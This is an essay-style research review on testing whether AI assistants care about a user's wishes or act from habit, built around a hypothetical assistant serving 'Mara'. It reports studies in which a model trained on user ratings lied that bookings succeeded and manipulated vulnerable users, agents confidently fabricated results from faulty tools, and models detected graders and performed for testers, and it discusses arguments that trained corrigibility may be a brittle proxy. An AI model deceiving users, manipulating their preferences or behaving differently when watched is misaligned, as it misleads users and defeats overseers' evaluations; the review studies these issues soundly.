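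Potham and Harms's examples show that corrigibility is not quite the same as caring about what someone wants. If the principal orders an agent to throw away all the food in the pantry and it gives the unexpired cans to a food bank, they count that as a failure, because the principal didn't expect that result. An agent that cared de dicto about the principal's wishes might well have guessed that the donation would be welcome. The tests they propose, such as whether an agent accepts shutdown and changes to its goals, are therefore mainly tests of corrigibility, and they test caring only where the two overlap. Their paper is a research plan and reports no results.

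Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that training can produce real corrigibility. In *“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that most goals are easier to achieve if nobody changes them. People would refuse a pill that made them want to commit murder, even if they would enjoy murder after taking it. Training a system to welcome changes to its goals works against this tendency. They argue that it also works against competence, because solving hard problems means finding ways around obstacles, and a developer's safeguards are obstacles. They expect training to yield "brittle proxies for corrigibility", behaviors that look right in training but differ subtly from what was intended. A model that has learned from human writing might also pass many tests by playing the part of a corrigible AI.

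The three positions predict different behavior from an assistant that finds the bug in its record of Mara's invitations. If Christiano is right, an assistant that serves her present wishes reasonably well will report the bug without prompting, even if such bugs never came up in training and the report will lead someone to retrain it. It will also get better at this as it becomes more capable, because it will predict her reaction more accurately. If Harms is right, an assistant trained only to be correctable will report more reliably than one trained to satisfy her, and the difference will be largest when the bug has distorted the assistant's idea of what is good for her. Repeated correction should also leave fewer failures of any kind. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect the assistant to report bugs well when they resemble the training examples, but to fail as the bugs become stranger, the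 assistant becomes more capable, and the correction becomes a greater threat to its goals.

Christiano partly agrees with this objection, since he accepts that learned corrigibility can fail in unfamiliar conditions. The disagreement is about whether a mostly corrigible system will help fix those failures or hide them. A single good result cannot settle this, because all three positions allow for an assistant that reports a familiar bug. A tester would need to measure how often models report faults as the models become more capable and the faults less familiar. The agent that always tested its guesses first, even when testing wasn't worthwhile, is a small example of training that rewarded good judgment but produced a rigid routine. However, its behavior was only inefficient, and nothing in the experiment gave it a reason to resist correction.

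## Tests in which the usual response stops serving the wish

A tester can also make it clear what Mara wants but change the effects of the assistant's actions, as in the case of her reversed calendar. An assistant that wants her to get what she wants then has a reason to respond differently, while one that acts on the inferred wish by habit does not.

### A calendar that is six hours out

Suppose Mara wants to meet at 9:00 a.m., and her assistant has been warned that a fault makes her calendar tool enter every meeting six hours later than requested. An assistant with only a habit of matching the requested time to the wish would request 9:00 a.m., which gives her a meeting at 3:00 p.m. An assistant that cares de dicto would request 3:00 a.m., so that the tool enters the meeting at 9:00 a.m. This is a harder test than a calendar that swaps mornings and afternoons, because an assistant that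 had only learned to do the opposite after a warning would pass that test but fail this one.

In one version, the assistant learns of the fault from a notice. If it succeeds, the best rival explanation is that it treated the notice as an instruction. "Bookings land six hours late" is close to an instruction to subtract six hours, which an assistant can follow without considering what Mara will get. The tester can weaken this explanation by reporting the fault in a technical log that contains no recommendations.

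In the other version, the assistant has to notice the problem itself. It requests 9:00 a.m., but the confirmation is for 3:00 p.m. Success is stronger evidence of caring in this version because nobody has suggested what to do, but failure is weaker evidence of habit because the assistant may have overlooked the problem. The tester should therefore record separately whether the assistant notices the problem and whether it changes its request.

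Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran such a test in 1,920 trials with six fairly small or old models. The models used software tools for jobs such as booking travel, and in most trials one tool call went wrong. When the tool returned an error message, the models treated the result as a problem 91.3% of the time. When it returned a plausible but wrong value, they did so 58.8% of the time, compared with 26.8% when nothing was wrong. Telling them to check each result made no difference. Models trained to reason at length noticed fewer problems than their ordinary counterparts but changed their plans more often, and the two groups recovered about equally well.

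Missing a fault can have worse effects than failing a task. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026), which covered 2,100 runs with faulty tools, four agents recovered correctly in 19–68% of runs and confidently gave a wrong answer in 6–26%. Wrong answers of this kind were most common when a tool returned partial data. When a tool refused outright, the agent usually admitted failure. An assistant would make the same kind of mistake if it told Mara her 9:00 a.m. meeting was booked after receiving a confirmation for 3:00 p.m.

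These experiments are a better test of whether an agent notices a fault than of whether it cares what the person wants. Each fault in Kraishan's tests occurred only once, and the tool then worked normally, so an agent could often recover by trying again out of habit. Mara's calendar, however, is wrong every time, so trying again would only book another afternoon meeting.

*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) describes a test with lasting reversals. On each trial, a model saw one of four nonsense words, such as "baf", and answered "left" or "right" for an imaginary payment. From time to time, the correct answer for every word switched without warning. A learner that realizes everything has switched needs only one mistake to adjust, whereas one that treats each word separately has to make a mistake on each.

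In some sessions, the models' accuracy fell to almost zero at the switch and rose to about 80% on the next trial, compared with over 90% for people in comparable sessions. Zeng and Wang selected these sessions by their accuracy on the trial after the switch, so how often such sessions occurred is more informative than the size of the jump. They were less common in models than in people, and more common in larger models than in smaller ones.

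Because the task alternated between two fixed arrangements, a model could switch quickly without predicting the results of its answers. It could identify the current arrangement and give the answers that went with it, like the latent-state agent in the two-step task. A six-hour shift that the assistant has never encountered would rule out that shortcut. Nobody appears to have published such a test, in which a person's wish stays fixed while a lasting fault makes the usual request produce a predictable wrong result.

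### A wish that needs a new kind of action

Suppose the calendar tool has stopped working. The assistant can still send messages, and the office receptionist keeps a paper list of rooms. In training, the assistant only booked meetings through the tool. If it is acting from habit, we should expect it to keep calling the tool, or to report the failure and stop. If it cares de dicto about what Mara wants, we should expect it to consider everything it can do to get her the meeting, and to write to the receptionist.

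Few actions are new to a language model. It has read countless stories in which someone asks a receptionist for help, so it may contact the receptionist only because that is the next step in a familiar story. It may also have a general habit of finishing whatever job it has been given, with no special concern for Mara. Failure doesn't prove that the assistant is acting from habit either, since it may think it isn't allowed to contact the receptionist. The tester should make clear in advance that such messages are allowed, and should preferably make the solution depend on an invented feature of the office that no story could have described.

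One of the faults in Kraishan's tests made a tool report that it was no longer available. The models then reached the same final state as in a normal run 39.9% of the time, whereas two normal runs of the same task agreed 63.3% of the time. Because the tool worked again on later calls, looking for another way was not necessarily the best response, so the lower agreement does not show that models are bad at finding one.

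Tests can also check whether a system keeps using an old means after it has lost its purpose. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how the model GPT-OSS-20B moved through a grid toward a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its wasted moves were toward the key.

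Fetching a useless key looks like a habit, but it could also be a precaution, since the instructions explained what keys were for. A stricter test would tell the model that there were no doors. In Mara's case, the comparable behavior would be for the assistant to keep writing to the receptionist after the tool is working again.

### A wish that nobody mentions

Suppose an assistant is preparing an expense report for Mara's employer when it reads in a message that the room for her meeting tomorrow will be closed for painting. The room next door is free. Nobody has asked the assistant about the meeting, and nobody will find out whether it saw the message. If it acts only on requests, it will finish the report and do nothing else. If it cares that Mara gets what she wants, whatever that is, it will move the meeting or at least leave her a note.

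An assistant might also do nothing because it cares. People often dislike uninvited help, and an assistant that cares about Mara's wishes has to consider that she may want to be left alone. *HALO* (2026), a test of assistants that act without being asked, distinguishes noticing a need from having permission to meet it, since the same facts may justify a reminder but not a purchase. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) reports a study of 30 people in which trust fell sharply after an assistant intervened in a way that didn't suit them, even if it got the right result. The tester could make restraint a less plausible explanation for doing nothing by including an old message in which Mara says she always wants to hear about room problems, and by providing a way to leave her a note without interrupting her.

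It is harder to convince a language model that nobody will know. Developers and researchers can read what it writes, and a message promising that nobody is watching would be suspicious. An assistant that helps Mara in secret may therefore be helping because it suspects someone is watching.

The closest experiment is Harfi, Salimi and colleagues' *ProactBench* (2026), which examines what models say after a user indicates that the job is finished. In one conversation, a user preparing an event installation signs off and mentions loading a hatchback the next day. One model wishes the user a safe drive. Another suggests packing the car in reverse order, so that the things needed first come out first. The best of the 16 models, GPT-5.5, offered something this useful in 37.2% of cases, and 14 of the models did so in fewer than 20%.

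Lack of ability does not seem to fully explain these failures. Qwen3.5-397B passed 72.9% of the tests early in a conversation, where it had to spot an unstated need behind a request, but only 17.0% of those after the user had signed off. Models' scores on the later tests were also only loosely related to their scores on standard ability tests. One model could evidently make welcome closing suggestions, though it usually didn't. When Harfi and colleagues showed it the criteria for a good one, people preferred its new replies to its usual ones in 80% of the comparisons that weren't ties.

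A model would show this pattern if requests triggered its goal of being helpful, but also if it had a policy of not prolonging conversations. The user was still there to read the reply, so the experiment did not test whether a model would act when nobody could thank it. No published experiment seems to combine an unmentioned wish with an assistant that believes nobody is watching.

### Changing what Mara wants

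The last test gives the assistant a way to make its job easier. Morning rooms are scarce, so a request for one succeeds only half the time, while an afternoon room is always free. The assistant could instead talk Mara into wanting an afternoon meeting. Suppose this works 90% of the time and doesn't change how well the meeting would suit her.

The predictions of de dicto caring depend on which wishes "whatever she wants" covers. An assistant might want Mara to get whatever she wants now, or it might want her to end up with whatever she wants by then. Philosophers call this a difference of scope, because the wishes that count are either fixed before the assistant acts or left open until afterward.

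The formula for de dicto caring used so far covers present wishes, because b describes what Mara wants before the assistant does anything. To cover later ones, let w′ be what she wants afterward. The assistant then picks the action with the highest value of

Σ P(o, w′ | a, x) × S(o, w′)

where the sum runs over every outcome and every later wish. Its action can now raise the score by changing w′ as well as by changing o.

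| Action | Score by her present wish | Score by whatever she wants afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Request a morning room | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Persuade her, then book an afternoon room | 0 | 0.9 |

An assistant that cares about her present wish would request the morning, and so would one that simply has a habit of acting on the wish it infers. An assistant that cares about satisfying whatever she ends up wanting would persuade her to want something else. So in this test, one form of caring would lead to worse behavior than the habit would.

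*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows why an assistant needs to do more than follow present wishes. Alice, who has health problems, tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later asks it to order some. If the assistant always follows her first wish, she can never change her mind, but if it always follows her latest one, it has a reason to soothe her worries about her health until she is happy to eat badly.

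In another example from Carroll and colleagues, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories, which he doesn't want to see. The first one scores −100 by his original preferences but turns him into a believer, so each later one scores 100. An assistant that adds up these scores over more than two steps will always convert him. The researchers compared eight ways of deciding which preferences should count, and found that each either permitted some objectionable influence or made the assistant too cautious to be of much use.

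A natural compromise is to follow Mara's changes of mind unless the assistant caused them, but conversation can affect people even when nobody is trying to persuade them. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) finds that talking to a language model temporarily shifted people's priorities toward personal concerns, even though the models had been told not to advocate values or recommend anything. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far and how fast a system may move someone's preferences from a baseline, such as how they would have developed with minimal intervention. These limits would prevent large shifts, but someone still has to choose the baseline, and a good argument would be treated the same as a trick if both moved Mara equally far.

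Mara presumably also wants not to be manipulated. An assistant that takes this present wish into account has a reason not to trick her, though it may still tell her honestly that rooms are easier to get in the afternoon. An assistant that cares only about what she ends up wanting has no such reason if it can also persuade her not to mind being tricked.

The best rival explanation of persuasion is that the assistant wants approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small language model to earn good ratings from simulated users, some of whom wanted to book a ticket. The booking tool returned an error that the users couldn't see, and they tended to rate the model badly if it admitted the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had worked. Sometimes it discouraged the user from traveling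 instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

The lies are more revealing than the discouragement. An assistant that wanted people to get what they want might talk them out of a trip it couldn't book. But it would have no reason to tell someone who still wanted to travel that they had a ticket, since that person would arrive at the airport without one. Both tactics make sense for a system that has learned to get good ratings.

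Real users may reward influence too. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality, and other severe risks, such as to users' values, were rarer. But in a separate set of conversations that users rated, those with at least moderate potential for such harm received more approval than average. Testers also need to include people who are easy to influence. In another experiment by Williams and colleagues, only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable, and the model learned to manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else.

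An assistant can also err by continuing to act on an old wish. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) studied assistants that let their earlier picture of a user override a new instruction. In one experiment, an assistant gave people a letter that suspended an arrangement instead of canceling it, and 75.0% of them sent it. Eleven of those who sent it still said at the end that they meant to cancel. The others had come around to suspension or settled on something else, so whether the assistant served them well depends on which of their wishes count.

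To find out whether an assistant is steering Mara toward whatever is easy, a tester could run the same conversation twice, once with plenty of afternoon rooms and once with plenty of morning ones. An assistant that simply favors afternoons would recommend them both times. One that influences her wishes to make them easier to satisfy would switch its advice, and the tester would then check whether it gave honest information about rooms or invented other reasons. Published work has come close to this test with assistants rewarded for good ratings, but apparently not with assistants rewarded for satisfying the person's later wishes.

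### Ruling out incompetence

An assistant that fails to correct for the six-hour shift may be unable to do the arithmetic. The tester can control for this by giving it the same faulty calendar and a different goal that involves no person, such as earning points for making a test entry appear at 9:00 a.m.

| Corrects for the shift to earn points | Corrects for the shift to serve Mara | Likeliest explanation |
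|---|---|---|
| No | No | It cannot use the information, so the test says nothing about caring |
| Yes | No | It can use the information but does not do so for her |
| No | Yes | It learned a response specific to people's bookings |
| Yes | Yes | It adapts its actions to serve her wish, for whatever reason |

The second row is the strongest evidence of a habit, as long as the assistant knows what Mara wants in both cases. The other tests need similar controls. Testers should check that an assistant that won't write to the receptionist for Mara can do so to complete an errand of its own, and that one that ignores the painters can spot a room closure when that is its job.

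Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, built a measure on the same idea. They define goal-directedness as how fully a model uses its abilities toward a goal it has been given:

(actual score − random score) / (best score its abilities allow − random score)

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a tool that measured their heights imprecisely. The researchers separately tested how accurately the model could estimate a block's height, then calculated how tall its towers would be if it always estimated that well. Suppose random choices give an average of 15 cm, full use of its abilities would give 18 cm, and it actually averages 16.5 cm. Its goal-directedness is then 0.5, because it achieved 1.5 cm of the possible 3 cm improvement over random choices.

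Most of the models scored below 1, often because they measured the blocks too few times when measuring was only one step in a larger job. Urging them to try harder helped only a little. These tests date from spring 2025 and used models far weaker than today's, but the method is still useful because it distinguishes lack of ability from lack of effort.

For Mara's assistant, the score would be how often she gets the meeting she wants, and the best possible score would be based on how well the assistant handles the same fault when it is working for points. A high score still wouldn't show whether the assistant was serving her or merely carrying out a task. Everitt and colleagues also admit that a model can measure a block many times because it is stuck repeating itself, which could be mistaken for dedication.

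Persistence is a poor sign of caring for another reason. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) examines whether people and models abandon a goal once another becomes better. GPT-5 stuck with its goals even more than people did, while Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to the best possible behavior. A caring assistant should persist in getting Mara what she wants, which means dropping a 9:00 a.m. meeting as soon as she no longer wants one.

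Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. If a mouse runs toward cheese, its goal could be this cheese, any cheese, or cheese right now, and each description can always be made more specific. An assistant's goal could likewise be that Mara gets what she wants, or that she gets it and notices. This is a good reason not to expect one number to establish a system's goal. But a test can still distinguish between two particular goals, and the case of the painters distinguishes between these two because Mara would never know that her meeting had been in danger.

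### When the system works out what the tester wants

The hardest problem comes from general deference. A system disposed to do whatever people seem to want may infer that its testers want to see it care, and behave accordingly. It need not be hostile or have any plan of its own. Psychologists face a milder version of this problem with human volunteers. Martin Orne used the term "demand characteristics" for the cues from which participants can infer what an experiment is meant to find.

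A system that caters to the tester may still reveal something about its abilities. To convince the tester in the case of the faulty calendar, it has to work out that a request for 3:00 a.m. will get Mara her meeting. If it does this in enough unfamiliar cases, it has shown that it can choose actions for their results. We still don't know whether it would do so for Mara if no tester seemed interested.

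Researchers can reduce the cues by keeping them out of the prompt. Højmark and colleagues did this by teaching preferences through documents, and they suggest using the same method to study other dispositions. Nobody seems to have tried it, but a researcher could use such documents to teach an assistant about the six-hour fault, so that the prompt wouldn't need a conspicuous notice. Two more copies could also learn about the testers, one that they admire initiative and the other that they admire literal obedience. If the assistant helped Mara only when it had learned that the testers admire initiative, it would be serving the testers. Models often fail to recall what they learned this way, however, so the researcher would have to check that each copy remembered both the fault and what the testers admire.

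An easier check is to ask whether the result was predictable. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, address claims that language models can be anxious or depressed. In a well-known experiment, GPT-4 scored higher on an anxiety questionnaire after reading about traumatic events and lower after a relaxation text. Schulz and Scheuber showed the same texts to three models from other developers and asked how a person who had read them would score. All three predicted the direction and size of both changes. GPT-4 might therefore have been continuing the text as human writing would lead one to expect, and the experiment can't distinguish this from an anxiety-like state.

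The assistant's response to a plain notice about the calendar would probably fail this check, since any model could predict that a helpful assistant will adjust the time. This doesn't prove that the assistant doesn't care, because a caring assistant would adjust it too. But because the result is predictable, the tester should look for cases in which stories about helpful assistants give no clear guidance.

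Schulz and Scheuber propose a related control for traits that come from training. An untrained copy of the model reads a description of the training and then takes the same test. If the copy behaves just like the trained model, the test hasn't shown that training did more than a description could. They reviewed 43 studies, and none of those involving a model trained on text had run either check.

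Evidence from inside the model could also help. Højmark and colleagues cite reports by Anthropic that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, though neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned one. When researchers weakened the internal representation of graders in Claude Fable 5, the model's behavior changed and it earned less reward, so the representation had been affecting what it did. A tester could weaken the same representation in Mara's assistant and see whether it still corrected for the faulty calendar. If it stopped, but could still make the correction when instructed to, it had probably been performing for the tester.

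Other researchers have looked inside models for the components of goal-directed action. Arghal and colleagues found a rough map of the grid and traces of planned moves in their model's internal activity, and its moves broadly matched both. Zeng and Wang found that in sessions with a fast switch, models represented which arrangement applied separately from which word they were processing. Training that encouraged this separation made such sessions 2.7 times as common. These results bear on how a model adapts, but finding a map of the grid inside a model doesn't show why the model tries to cross it.

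The most direct internal test of habit has been designed but not run. Schulz and Scheuber describe an agent that learns by experience which responses earn which rewards, with one copy trained briefly and another at length. The experimenter then makes one reward worthless and tests the agents without feedback. If an agent keeps responding for the worthless reward, the experimenter silences the internal pathway that links cues directly to responses. An agent acting from habit should then stop, while one that never properly learned which response earned which reward should continue. The agent reads the same text before and after the silencing, so it can't be reacting to a hint about what the experimenter expects. The test requires the habit and the knowledge of outcomes to occupy separable parts of the network, which may not be true of a large language model.

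### A habit that could pass every test

A skeptic can accept all these results and still say that the assistant has only a more elaborate habit. Any set of tests is finite, so some collection of learned responses would pass it. If the assistant corrects for a six-hour shift and then writes to the receptionist, it may have learned one response to shifts and another to broken tools.

The objection is logically correct, and Block's lookup table shows that behavior cannot rule it out. But a collection of separate responses has to grow with every new kind of fault. A rule such as "subtract the error" covers any shift, but it does not help when the tool is broken or when the fault moves only meetings with more than five guests. A single procedure covers all these cases by predicting what each available action would lead to and choosing one that gets Mara what she wants.

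An assistant that followed this procedure would meet Dickinson's two criteria for goal-directed action. The skeptic could still call the procedure a habit because the assistant learned it through reward and now follows it automatically. But people also learn much of their concern for one another through praise and practice until it becomes automatic. Calling an assistant's deference a habit is useful when it predicts that the assistant will go wrong once the usual response stops working. If the assistant never goes wrong in that way, the word describes only how it was trained and doesn't help Mara predict what it will do next.
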